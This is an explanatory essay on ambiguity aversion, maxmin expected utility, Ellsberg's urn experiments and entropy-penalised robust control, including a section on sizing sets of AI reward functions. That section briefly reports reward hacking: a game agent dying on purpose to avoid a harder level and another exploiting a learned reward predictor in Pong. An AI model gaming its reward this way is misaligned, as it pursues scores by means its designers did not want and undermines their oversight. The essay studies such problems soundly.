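# Ambiguity aversion and robust control as precedents for sizing a set of AI objectives

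## Acting on the worst case in a set, and why its size matters

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Robust control is a family of methods, which engineers developed and economists later adopted, for choosing actions that still perform tolerably when the model behind them is wrong. Both lead to the same kind of rule, which judges each action by how it does under the worst of several candidate models. A larger set of models generally leads to more cautious decisions. Designers of AI systems who doubt that they have written down the right objective can apply the same rule to a set of objectives, and they too have to decide how large to make the set.

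### Risk and ambiguity

Risk means that an outcome is unknown but its probability is known, as with the toss of a fair coin. Under ambiguity the probability is also unknown, as with a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty and thought that profits compensated entrepreneurs for bearing it, as the economists Hansen and Sargent recount. Leonard Savage contradicted Knight in 1954 with a set of axioms about behaviour. A person who obeys them acts as if every event had a single definite probability, including the bent coin landing heads.

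Such a person ranks actions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability of that state, and u(a, s) measures how good the result is for the decision maker. The formula requires a single probability distribution P.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, drop that requirement. Someone with too little information to settle on one probability distribution considers a set C of them, and values an action at the lowest expected utility that any member gives it:

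V(a) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

The decision maker then picks the action with the highest V(a), so the rule is called maxmin expected utility. The worst-case model for an action is the member of C that produces the minimum. Different actions can have different worst cases. For a bet on heads, it is the coin that lands heads least often, and for a bet on tails, it is the coin that lands heads most often.

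Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions ranks actions in this way for some set C. The theorem puts almost no limit on what C contains. C can contain a single probability distribution, which gives ordinary expected utility, or every distribution on the states, which values each action by its worst possible outcome. The conditions allow every degree of caution between these extremes, so deciding how cautious to be requires some other argument.

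A decision maker could put probabilities on the members of C and average over them. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe people who refuse to do this and instead choose as though "a perverse nature chooses the worst from within his set of models". The hostile opponent is a device for finding where a plan is weak, and nobody needs to believe in it. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, later distinguish doubt about how much weight each of several models deserves from worry that all of them are somewhat wrong. A set of models can represent either concern.

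### What another model does to the decision

Adding a model to C can never raise V(a), because all the earlier models remain in the set and the new model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Since this holds for every action, the highest guaranteed value across actions cannot rise either.

A bet on one coin toss gains 40 units of utility on heads and loses 20 on tails, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the coin is fair, the bet is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. If heads comes up only a quarter of the time, it is worth 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5. A decision maker whose set holds only the fair-coin model takes the bet, with a guaranteed value of 10. Adding the second model to the set lowers the guaranteed value to −5, so the decision maker does nothing instead, even though there is no new evidence about the coin.

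Someone who averaged over the two models, giving the biased coin probability w, would value the bet at 10 − 15w and find it attractive until w exceeded two thirds. Under maxmin, the biased coin determines the bet's value as soon as it is in the set, however far-fetched it is. A maxmin decision maker must therefore put all the judgment that a Bayesian would express through weights into whether to include each model, which is a lot to settle with a yes or no.

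The size that matters is how far the set extends in the directions that lower expected utility, not how many models it contains. Expected utility is linear in the probability of heads, so a coin that lands heads 30 or 40 percent of the time never gives the bet a lower expected utility than the 25 percent coin does. A set of two coins therefore has the same guaranteed value, −5, as the infinite set that also includes every coin between them.

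A larger set favours actions whose value varies little from model to model, and doing nothing is not always such an action. It is in the example, because it is worth 0 under both coins. But the value of withholding a medical treatment does vary, because the untreated patient dies under some models of the illness. Once the set includes such a model, treating may be the cautious choice.

### Distance from a baseline model

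In most applications the decision maker has one model that seems better than the rest, typically because someone has estimated it from data. This is the baseline model, which Hansen and Sargent (2004) call the approximating model, and the other models in the set are near it. A number in their set-up bounds the specification error the decision maker allows for. Grand-Clément (2026) builds a set in a similar way in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes on sequential decisions. He starts from the observed frequencies with which one state of a system follows another and includes every probability within a margin of those frequencies. The margin can depend on the number of observations.

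"Near" needs a measure. The usual one in this literature is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rival model Q and a baseline P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σₛ Q(s) · ln( Q(s) / P(s) )

The ratio inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under the rival than under the baseline. Relative entropy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio when the rival is true.

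The two coins make this concrete. Let P be the fair coin and Q the one that lands heads a quarter of the time. A head is half as likely under Q as under P, and a tail one and a half times as likely. So

D(Q‖P) = 0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.75 × ln 1.5 = −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131

If the coin really is Q, each toss adds 0.131 on average to the log of the evidence for Q. The tosses are independent, so the average total after 100 of them is 13.1. That corresponds to odds of roughly 480,000 to 1, and hardly anyone would still mistake the coin for a fair one. A coin with a 40 percent chance of heads has a relative entropy of only 0.020 from the fair coin. After 100 tosses its average total is 2.0, or odds of about 7.5 to 1, so some doubt would remain.

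Economists value the measure mainly for this link to evidence. It lets Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection-error probabilities, the chances of mistaking one model for another in a sample of given length, to guide how much robustness to require. If the set holds every coin within a chosen relative entropy of the fair one, the bet's worst case is the coin with the lowest chance of heads.

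| Relative entropy allowed | Lowest chance of heads in the set | Guaranteed value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.005 | 45% | 7 |
| 0.020 | 40% | 4 |
| 0.057 | 33⅓% | 0 |
| 0.131 | 25% | −5 |
| 0.693 | 0% | −20 |

The bet beats doing nothing as long as the allowance stays below 0.057. A single number thus settles the decision, and anyone who wants to defend the decision has to defend the number. (Under multiplier preferences, a close relative of this rule, any model may be the worst case, but its relative entropy times a fixed price counts against it.)

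Relative entropy is not symmetric. Taking the fair coin as the rival and the biased one as the baseline gives 0.144 instead of 0.131. More seriously, relative entropy is infinite if the baseline assigns probability zero to an event and the rival does not, so no finite allowance will admit such a rival. A set built this way protects the decision maker against wrong odds but not against possibilities missing from the baseline.

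### When the objective is the unknown

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system to collect as much reward as possible from a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does or brings about. These rules go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a video-game agent that died on purpose rather than enter a level where points were harder to score, and another that volleyed a Pong ball indefinitely because this exploited a learned predictor of reward. A developer who has reason to distrust any one reward function may keep several as a set of objectives. The developer then looks for the policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) whose lowest score across the set is as high as possible.

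Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write this down as

max over f of min over r in R of Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a)

where R is the set of reward functions that fit current knowledge, and f(s, a) is how often, with later occasions discounted, a policy takes action a in state s. The structure is that of maxmin expected utility. An expected score is a sum of frequencies times values; the economist doubts the frequencies, and the AI designer doubts the values. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) poses a maxmin problem of this sort against reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by unwanted means.

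The argument about adding members also applies here, because it relies only on taking the minimum over a set. Turner's thesis describes a robotic factory assistant that might break expensive equipment. If we assign it the payoffs from the coin bet, rushing across the factory floor is worth 10 under a reward for parts delivered and −5 under a reward that also penalizes damage, while standing still is worth 0 under both. The maxmin policy is to rush if the set contains only the delivery reward, and to stand still if it contains both.

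Suppose the developer had instead guarded against ten variants of the delivery reward, none of which penalized damage. The robot would rush, and planning for the worst case over the ten would give no protection against damage, because the right objective was not among them. Grand-Clément makes the corresponding point for probability models. The guarantee covers only models in the set, so when the set comes from random data, a policy chosen against it achieves its guaranteed worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the true model.

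A set that is too large fails in another way. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two candidate rewards, one giving 1 for the first action only and the other giving 1 for the second only. The best policy tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions, which guarantees an average of one half per period. With ten actions and ten such rewards, the guarantee falls to a tenth, and with a thousand of each, to a thousandth. If the set contains every reward function within some bounds, each policy gets the lowest possible score under at least one of them, so all policies tie and the rule no longer recommends anything. If the designer also stipulates that inaction scores 0 under every reward function in the set, the rule chooses inaction.

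Regan and Boutilier regard maxmin policies as too conservative and propose minimax regret instead. A policy's regret on a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and the designer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the factory, standing still forgoes 10 on the delivery reward, and rushing does 5 worse than standing still on the reward that penalizes damage. Minimax regret therefore has the robot rush across the floor, whereas maxmin has it stand still. The size of the set is still a problem, because adding a reward function can raise a policy's largest regret but never lower it.

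Sets of objectives also raise difficulties that sets of probability models do not. Probabilities sum to one, whereas rewards come in arbitrary units. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but changes the worst case over a set. If the first of Grand-Clément's two rewards is 10 instead of 1, the maxmin policy takes the first action only one time in eleven. Relative entropy also does not apply directly to two reward functions, because it compares probability distributions.

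It is harder to find evidence for sizing a set of reward functions than for sizing a set of probabilities. Watching a system run shows which probabilities are right, so more data can justify a smaller set, but it may not show which reward function is right. In Grand-Clément's example, a policy that had access to the reward it received would identify the true function after one period and do well from then on, but the usual formulation gives it access only to states and actions. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" and look to people for evidence, such as bounds stated by an expert, answers to questions, and observed behaviour. It is far from obvious whether such evidence can be used the way economists use a sample of data to size a set of models. That leaves open what should determine the size of a set of AI objectives, and whether the economists' method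 can do so.

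## Ellsberg's urns: a set of probabilities inferred from choices

One way to size a set of models is to infer it from the choices of the person who holds it. If someone guards against several probability distributions at once, that should affect which bets they accept, so an observer who offers suitable bets could work out how far the set extends. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described in 1961.

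### Four bets on one urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. A person chooses first between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black, and then between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. The most common answers were red in the first choice, and black or yellow in the second.

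No single probability distribution fits both answers. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer simply takes the bet that is more likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. Preferring red to black therefore means

P(red) > P(black)

and preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The argument does not depend on 30 of the balls being red, so a private hunch about the urn cannot make the choices consistent.

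These choices break one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same when some event happens, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. The two choices differ only in what both bets pay on yellow, which is nothing in the first choice and $100 in the second.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg was interested in reasonable people who knowingly break the axioms. He tried his bets on leading theorists and let them reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last tested him, and stood by his choices. A minority instead preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

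### An interval for the chance of black

A set of distributions accounts for the common answers. Let q, the chance of black, lie between 1/3 − e and 1/3 + e, where e is from 0 to 1/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − q. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility ranks the bets by their lowest chance of winning across this set.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance over the interval |
|---|---|---|
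| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | q | 1/3 − e |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | 2/3 − e |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A bet on red beats a bet on black by e, and a bet on black or yellow beats a bet on red or yellow by the same amount. Any positive e produces this pattern, while e = 0 makes the person indifferent in both choices.

The four bets reveal very little about the size of the set, because someone with e = 0.001 and someone with e = 1/3 make the same choices. The interval need not be symmetric, since it only has to contain values on both sides of one third.

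To measure e, an experimenter can offer a person a choice between the bet on black and a bet with a known chance m of winning the same $100, and adjust m until the person is indifferent. Then m = 1/3 − e, so e = 1/3 − m. Someone who treats the bet on black as equal to a known 28 percent chance has an e of 0.053, or about five balls out of 90. The same person should treat the bet on red or yellow as equal to a known chance of about 61 percent. If they name a different figure, the interval of probabilities for black is not centered on 1/3, and its ends are m and one minus the figure they name. The person's utility for money does not affect the measurement because all the bets have the same two prizes.

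### The conditions behind a revealed set

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the same can be done well beyond this urn. In their theory, people choose among acts. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state, so it involves no ambiguity. Two acts can be mixed state by state. For example, an equal mix of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives an even chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow, and nothing if it is red.

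Three of their conditions also appear in ordinary expected utility. The person can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two conditions distinguish the theory from expected utility.

Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, they find any mixture of the two at least as good as either one. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each guarantee a 1/3 − e chance of winning. The even mixture wins with probability ½q + ½(2/3 − q) = 1/3 whatever the urn contains. An expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent to this mixing. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker may prefer the mixture for the protection it gives, and never considers it worse.

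Certainty independence weakens the standard independence axiom, under which a person who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. The urn shows why this is too strong. If the bets on red and black are each mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the guaranteed chances are 1/3 − e/2 for the mixture with red and 1/3 for the mixture with black, so the preference for red reverses. These mixtures are half-strength versions of the second pair of bets, so Ellsberg's second choice is his first choice mixed with a bet on yellow. The preference reverses because a bet on yellow protects against a shortage of black balls, which helps the bet on black but not the bet on red. A constant act offers no such protection, because it is worth the same whatever the urn contains. If h is a lottery with a known chance c, an even mixture guarantees ½(1/3)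 + ½c with red and ½(1/3 − e) + ½c with black, and red stays ahead. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is constant.

These five conditions lead to maxmin expected utility, and anyone who follows that rule also meets them. The set C can always be taken to be closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. A sixth condition, that the person is not indifferent among all acts, makes C unique.

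The proof of uniqueness supposes that two different sets represent the same preferences. One of them must contain a distribution that lies outside the other. Because the other set is closed and convex, some act has a lower expected utility under this distribution than under any member of that set. The two sets therefore assign different values to the act. If a constant act is worth the lower of these values, one set makes the person indifferent between the two acts, while the other makes them strictly prefer the original act. The two sets therefore cannot represent the same preferences.

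So if two such sets differ in size, they lead to different decisions in at least one choice. The theorem does not determine whether a set includes the averages of its members, but, as with the two coins, including them changes no guaranteed value. All of this assumes that the person's choices meet the conditions.

### How common ambiguity aversion is, and how strong

Ambiguity aversion is common in the laboratory but far from universal. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 Ellsberg-type experiments in 2015 and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects counted as ambiguity averse.

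To measure the strength of ambiguity aversion, Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked students at the University of British Columbia to price bets on four urns of ten balls each. The students picked red or black and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A random offer then decided whether they sold it, which gave them a reason to state their true price. A first group of 104 students could win C$2 per urn, and a second group of 38 could win C$20.

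| Contents of the urn | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls picked at random from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chance | $0.95 | $7.74 |

On average, subjects priced bets on the unknown urn 17 percent lower than bets on the half-and-half urn at low stakes and 20 percent lower at high stakes. If utility were proportional to money, a 20 percent discount would mean that the average subject guarded against a chance of winning as low as about 40 percent, rather than assuming 50 percent. Only 28 of the 142 subjects priced the two urns the same.

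The last two urns in the table also test the theory. A bet on either has a one-half chance of winning, decided in two stages, so a decision maker who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler should price them like the half-and-half urn and only the unknown urn lower. Of the 23 subjects who priced the three known urns alike, 22 gave the unknown urn the same price. That left one subject of 142 who fitted maxmin with more than one distribution in the set. Exact equality of prices is a harsh test, and Halevy points out that versions of maxmin built without known lotteries make no prediction about two-stage ones. But the result suggests that much apparent caution about unknown odds is trouble with two-stage odds, which would be a poor reason to enlarge a set of models. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports a similar experiment on students and policy makers. Most of them handled simple two-stage lotteries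 correctly, and the link with ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it had stated odds.

*How much ambiguity aversion* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives weaker evidence for a sizeable e. The experiment kept Ellsberg's bets but used cards instead of balls, with white replacing yellow, and varied the share of red cards. It used three successive choices to find the share at which a subject was indifferent between red and black, and three more to find the share at which they were indifferent between the two-colour bets. Someone with a single probability in mind switches at the same share in both comparisons, and at one third if they think black and white equally likely. Someone with a set of probabilities around equal odds switches below one third in the first comparison and above it in the second. If they guarded against every possible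 mix of black and white cards, they would switch at 0 in the first and one half in the second.

About a third of the observations fell close to one third in both comparisons. The rule that guards against every possible mix fitted very badly. In the best-fitting model, subjects assigned roughly equal odds and deviated from them at random, somewhat more often towards caution. Subjects in this model gave the answer that matched their underlying preference about 90 percent of the time when that answer was the cautious one and 80 percent when it was not. Binmore and colleagues could reject a model without this bias at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level.

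The contrast with earlier work comes partly from the scoring. On the one-colour bets alone, 53, 68 and 73 percent of observations in the three versions of the experiment looked clearly ambiguity averse. Requiring caution in both comparisons lowered these percentages. That requirement is reasonable for inferring an interval, because each comparison measures one end of it.

The way an experiment pays its subjects can also hide ambiguity aversion. Many experiments pay for only one choice, picked at random, and a subject who notices this can bet on black in one question and on white in another. Together the two bets give a known chance of winning, as Raiffa argued in 1961, which makes an ambiguity-averse person look neutral. Binmore and colleagues removed the simplest version of this opportunity from their last experiment and still found only slight aversion. However, *Randomize at your own Risk*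 reports that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treat a whole experiment as a single problem, so experiments that pay for one random choice probably undercount them.

The results also depended on the wording of the bets, the subject pool, or both. The bet described as "not red" at Harvard was described as "black and white" at University College London, and answers differed significantly between the two versions of the experiment. Some studies find that people prefer the ambiguous option when the bets involve losses instead of gains. Such people violate uncertainty aversion, so no set of distributions represents them under the maxmin rule. An e inferred from choices therefore measures one person under one description of the problem, and it is hard to see how it could serve as a general standard for how large a set should be.

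### What people do not know and how much they mind

Even if e were perfectly stable, a large value could mean either that the person knows little about the urn or that they know a good deal and strongly dislike the remaining doubt. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses only choices as input, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, although many readers take C to be the person's information.

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, make the information part of the problem. The decision maker hears that the true distribution lies in a given set P and then ranks pairs, each of which consists of a set and an act. Under their conditions the person applies maxmin to a selected set that lies inside P. With some further conditions the selected set is

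(1 − ε) · s(P) + ε · P

where s(P) is a central point of P (the Steiner point) and ε, between 0 and 1, says how much of P's width survives as the person shrinks it towards that point. At ε = 0 the person is an expected-utility maximizer who uses the central distribution, and at ε = 1 they guard against everything in P. The formula gives each act a weighted average of its expected utility under the central distribution and its minimum over P. Ellsberg had already suggested a rule of this form for people who act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates".

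In the urn, P contains every chance of black from 0 to 2/3, so the central point is 1/3 and e = ε/3. Suppose one person knows only this, a second also learns that between 25 and 35 of the balls are black, and both treat the bet on black as equal to a known chance of 28.3 percent. Both have an e of 0.05, and by Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem they have the same set. But the first person's information extends 1/3 on either side of the centre, which gives ε = 0.15, while the second's extends only 1/18, which gives ε = 0.9. The same set can therefore belong to someone who is rather relaxed about a great deal of ignorance or to someone who guards against nearly everything that is left open.

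Gajdos and colleagues also call person A more averse to imprecision than person B if A chooses the precise version of a bet over the imprecise one whenever B does. This is true exactly when A's selected set contains B's. The comparison doesn't require A and B to have the same attitude to risk. It keeps the information fixed, so a larger selected set here does mean more caution.

The same choices could also come from a person who gives some weight to the best case. Under a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, a bet is worth (1 − h) times its lowest value plus h times its highest. For a bet on black with q anywhere within w of one third, this comes to 1/3 − (1 − 2h)w, which is the value in Gajdos and colleagues' formula with ε = 1 − 2h. Bets on such an urn therefore cannot distinguish a person who ignores the extreme distributions from one who considers every distribution with some optimism.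 Binmore and colleagues tested Hurwicz's rule and found support for it only with h near one half, where ε is near zero.

The separation works because the experimenter announces P. Gajdos and colleagues offer no theory of how such information arises, and outside the laboratory someone has to construct P from evidence. That person must also choose ε, and even plentiful evidence about the urn does not determine how much of the remaining doubt one should guard against.

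### Free information and sunk costs

A set of probabilities inferred from choices also has to make sense over a sequence of decisions. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that anyone who follows Ellsberg's choices through such a sequence ought to find them absurd. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* presents their main examples in order to answer them.

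In one example, with the colours changed to match the urn above, a woman bets on red or black and also wins if the ball is yellow. She can bet at once or first learn, at no charge, whether the ball is yellow. If she bets at once, she chooses black, because black and yellow together guarantee a 2/3 chance of winning. If she first learns that the ball is not yellow, she updates every distribution in her set. When the set is as wide as the urn allows, the chance of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3, so she bets on red. Judged before she learns anything, this plan wins on red or yellow and guarantees only a 1/3 chance. She foresees that she would switch to red, so she refuses the information.

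A narrower interval makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. For any positive e, she would switch to red after the news, and listening would lower her guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 2/3 − e. She would give up as much as e of that chance to avoid hearing true, relevant news.

Siniscalchi denies that the bettor dislikes information. Waiting brings her news, but it also leaves the choice to a later time, when her preferences will be different. If she could commit in advance to betting on black whatever the news, the news could do her no harm. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sensibly bind themselves against urges with a physical basis, such as smoking, but they regard a model of probabilities as a mental construct that a person can revise if it leads to trouble. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study only preferences that have already survived such reflection,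 and that anyone who still objects is expressing a taste of their own. This answers the charge of irrationality, but anyone who cannot commit still loses by refusing the information, and the loss grows with the size of the set.

The two sides also disagree about where Ellsberg's choices come from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that subjects misapply a habit and behave as though the experimenter were an opponent trying to make them lose. Siniscalchi finds this hard to believe of most subjects across so many countries and age groups. Binmore and colleagues later found some support for Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suspicion. They counted and shuffled cards in front of subjects to remove any thought of cheating, and found little ambiguity aversion. But they ran no comparison group with grounds for distrust, so the size of distrust's effect is unknown.

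Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that, to keep to the original plan, a decision maker should respond to news by dropping the distributions that would overturn it. This rule lets sunk costs affect later choices. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, again with the colours changed, a yellow ball now pays nothing unless the woman pays $3 beforehand, in which case it pays $10. A correct bet on red or black pays $10 either way. If utility is proportional to money, paying and then betting on black guarantees an expected 10 × 2/3 − 3 = $3.67, while not paying and betting on red guarantees an expected $3.33, so she pays. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, the rule has her drop every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, and she bets on black as planned. At a price of $4 she would not have paid, so she would have kept the whole set and bet on red.

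Siniscalchi answers that the price only determines which plan is best at the outset, and that someone who adopts Hanany and Klibanoff's rule has chosen to let earlier plans influence later beliefs. His title refers to the known result that a theory can have any two, but not all three, of these properties: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan that was best at the start.

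He shares some of the unease about this rule, though, and gives an example about the size of the set. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the person learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the rule keeps every distribution in the set. If it would have paid as much as a winning bet, the rule keeps only the distribution that gives the three colours equal chances. The person has the same information in both cases, but the set is an interval in the first and a point in the second because of a prize that is no longer available.

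## The household that distrusts its income model: robust control with an entropy penalty

Ellsberg's subjects had no model to start from, because nobody told them how many of the 60 balls were black. A household deciding how much to save can usually estimate a model of its income from past data, but it may suspect that the estimate is somewhat wrong. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) works out how much such a household would save and what it would pay for risky assets. The paper takes its motto from Descartes, who imagined a powerful and malignant being bent on deceiving him, and it gives the household a similar opponent.

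### A saver and an imagined opponent

In a simple version of the problem, the household receives some income each quarter, consumes c and saves the rest at a gross return of R. It maximizes

−E Σₜ βᵗ (cₜ − b)²

where b is a level of consumption at which it would want nothing more, and β, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to next quarter relative to this one. The value of a little extra consumption, its marginal utility, is proportional to b − c, so it falls in a straight line as consumption rises. If βR = 1 and the household trusts its model, it consumes the amount it expects to be able to sustain, and it changes that amount only when its forecast of income changes. How uncertain the forecast is makes no difference.

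The 1999 model adds habits, so that past consumption reduces the satisfaction from present consumption. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, restate the model and give the estimates, which use American consumption and investment data from 1970 to 1996. Income has two components. A shock to one shrinks to about a tenth of its size within three years. A shock to the other, once it has built up, fades by only 0.2 percent a quarter, so half of it remains after nearly 80 years. The second kind of shock has a far larger effect on how much the household can sustainably consume, and 27 years of data are too few to estimate precisely how slowly it fades.

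Under the baseline model, next quarter's income differs from the forecast by a random shock with a mean of zero. The opponent can shift that mean by v standard deviations, and v can depend on everything that has happened so far. For instance, the opponent could lower income a little more whenever income is already low, so that bad times last longer than the baseline implies. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) gives the relative entropy of such a shift as v²/2 in each quarter, which is only 0.005 for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

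There are two ways to keep the opponent in check. Let U(a) be the household's total discounted utility from a savings plan a, P the baseline model, and Q the model that the opponent chooses. Constraint preferences give the opponent a budget η of relative entropy:

max over a of min over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ η of E_Q[U(a)]

This is maxmin expected utility, with C consisting of every model within η of the baseline. Multiplier preferences allow the opponent any model but charge a price θ for each unit of relative entropy:

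max over a of min over Q of { E_Q[U(a)] + θ · D(Q‖P) }

The penalty enters with a plus sign because the opponent minimizes the total. A higher θ penalizes distortion more heavily, so the household trusts its baseline more, and at an infinite θ it maximizes ordinary expected utility. The multiplier version sets no boundary on which models count, so θ plays the role that the size of the set plays in the constraint version.

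### Solving for the worst-case model

With finitely many states, the opponent's problem under multiplier preferences is to choose the probabilities Q(s) that minimize

Σₛ Q(s)U(s) + θ Σₛ Q(s) ln( Q(s)/P(s) )

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each Q(s) equal to a common constant κ gives

U(s) + θ ln( Q(s)/P(s) ) + θ = κ

so ln(Q(s)/P(s)) equals −U(s)/θ plus a term that is the same in every state. Choosing that term so that the probabilities sum to one gives the worst-case model:

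Q*(s) = P(s) e^(−U(s)/θ) / E_P[ e^(−U/θ) ]

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It multiplies the baseline probability of each state by a factor that grows as utility in that state falls. The objective is convex in Q, so this solution is the minimum. Putting it back into the objective cancels the U terms and leaves

V(a) = −θ ln E_P[ e^(−U(a)/θ) ]

The household can therefore evaluate a plan using only the baseline model instead of searching over rival models. Over many quarters, it applies the formula one quarter at a time to the value of its future, as Christensen (2019) sets out in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*.

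A two-period example shows how the tilt affects saving. A household earns 10 today and will earn either 14 or 6 tomorrow, with equal chances under the baseline. Its utility from consuming c in each period is −½(20 − c)², with no discounting and no interest. Expected income tomorrow equals income today, so a household that trusts the baseline saves nothing.

Suppose instead that θ is 65.5 and the household considers saving 1. Its total utility will be −73 if income is high and −145 if it is low. The tilt multiplies the odds of low income by e^(72/65.5), which is 3, so the worst-case chance of low income is 75 percent. The last column of the table gives the value of the same plans under constraint preferences with η = 0.131, which also allows the chance of low income to be as high as 75 percent.

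| Amount saved | Expected utility under the baseline | Worst-case chance of low income, θ = 65.5 | Value, θ = 65.5 | Value, η = 0.131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −108 | 77% | −119.5 | −128 |
| 1 | −109 | 75% | −118.4 | −127 |
| 2 | −112 | 73% | −119.5 | −128 |

The household does best to save 1. At that point, saving a little more would reduce its utility today at a rate of 11 and, under the worst-case model, raise its expected utility tomorrow at a rate of 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 5 = 11. The worst-case model also depends on how much the household saves. A household that saves more has less to lose from a low income, so the opponent gains less by making a low income more likely.

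QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* contrasts this motive with the usual reason for precautionary saving, which requires marginal utility to rise ever more steeply as consumption falls. Here marginal utility is linear, and the household saves only because its income forecast might be too high. Its saving also responds to volatility. If tomorrow's income will be either 16 or 4, a household that trusts its forecast still saves nothing, while one with a θ of 65.5 saves 1.9.

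### Same saving, different rankings

Both versions lead the household in the table to save 1. The match is no accident, because θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the opponent's budget, meaning the rate at which the household's guaranteed utility falls as the budget grows. In the example, raising η from 0.13 to 0.14 costs the household about 0.65 of guaranteed utility. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, write K(η) for the best value under a budget and V(θ) for the best value under a price, and link them by

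V(θ) = min over η ≥ 0 of { K(η) + θη }

K(η) = max over θ ≥ 0 of { V(θ) − θη }

For each θ there is then a matching η that leads to the same plan. The argument works only if the order in which the household and the opponent choose doesn't matter. That holds in the example because the household can save any amount and its marginal utility falls as it consumes more. It can fail if the household has to choose between a few separate plans.

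Suppose an employer offers to replace tomorrow's uncertain income with a certain one, which the household must accept or refuse outright. A household that trusts the baseline accepts any certain income above 9.2. With θ = 65.5 it accepts anything above 8.2, and with η = 0.131 anything above 7.5. If the employer offers 8, the household with θ = 65.5 refuses and the one with η = 0.131 accepts, even though both save the same amount without the offer. The multiplier version values the uncertain income more highly because it adds back the penalty of 8.6 on the opponent's distortion. A certain income can't be distorted, so it has no penalty to add back. Christensen makes the general point that the two versions are observationally equivalent but rank consumption plans differently.

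The match between θ and η also holds for only one problem. When tomorrow's income is 16 or 4, the household with the fixed entropy budget η still fears a 75 percent chance of low income and saves 1.5. The household with the fixed penalty θ fears an 82 percent chance and saves 1.9, because the opponent gains more from distorting the probabilities when the stakes are larger. A θ chosen for one decision therefore implies a different degree of distrust in another. Hansen and Sargent call the parameter context-specific in their 2001 paper.

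Even so, economists mostly use the multiplier version because it is easier to solve. Under constraint preferences, the household must track how much of the budget the opponent has left, which adds a variable to every later decision.

### Distrust or extra risk aversion

The formula −θ ln E_P[e^(−U/θ)] ranks plans in the same order as

E_P[ −e^(−U/θ) ]

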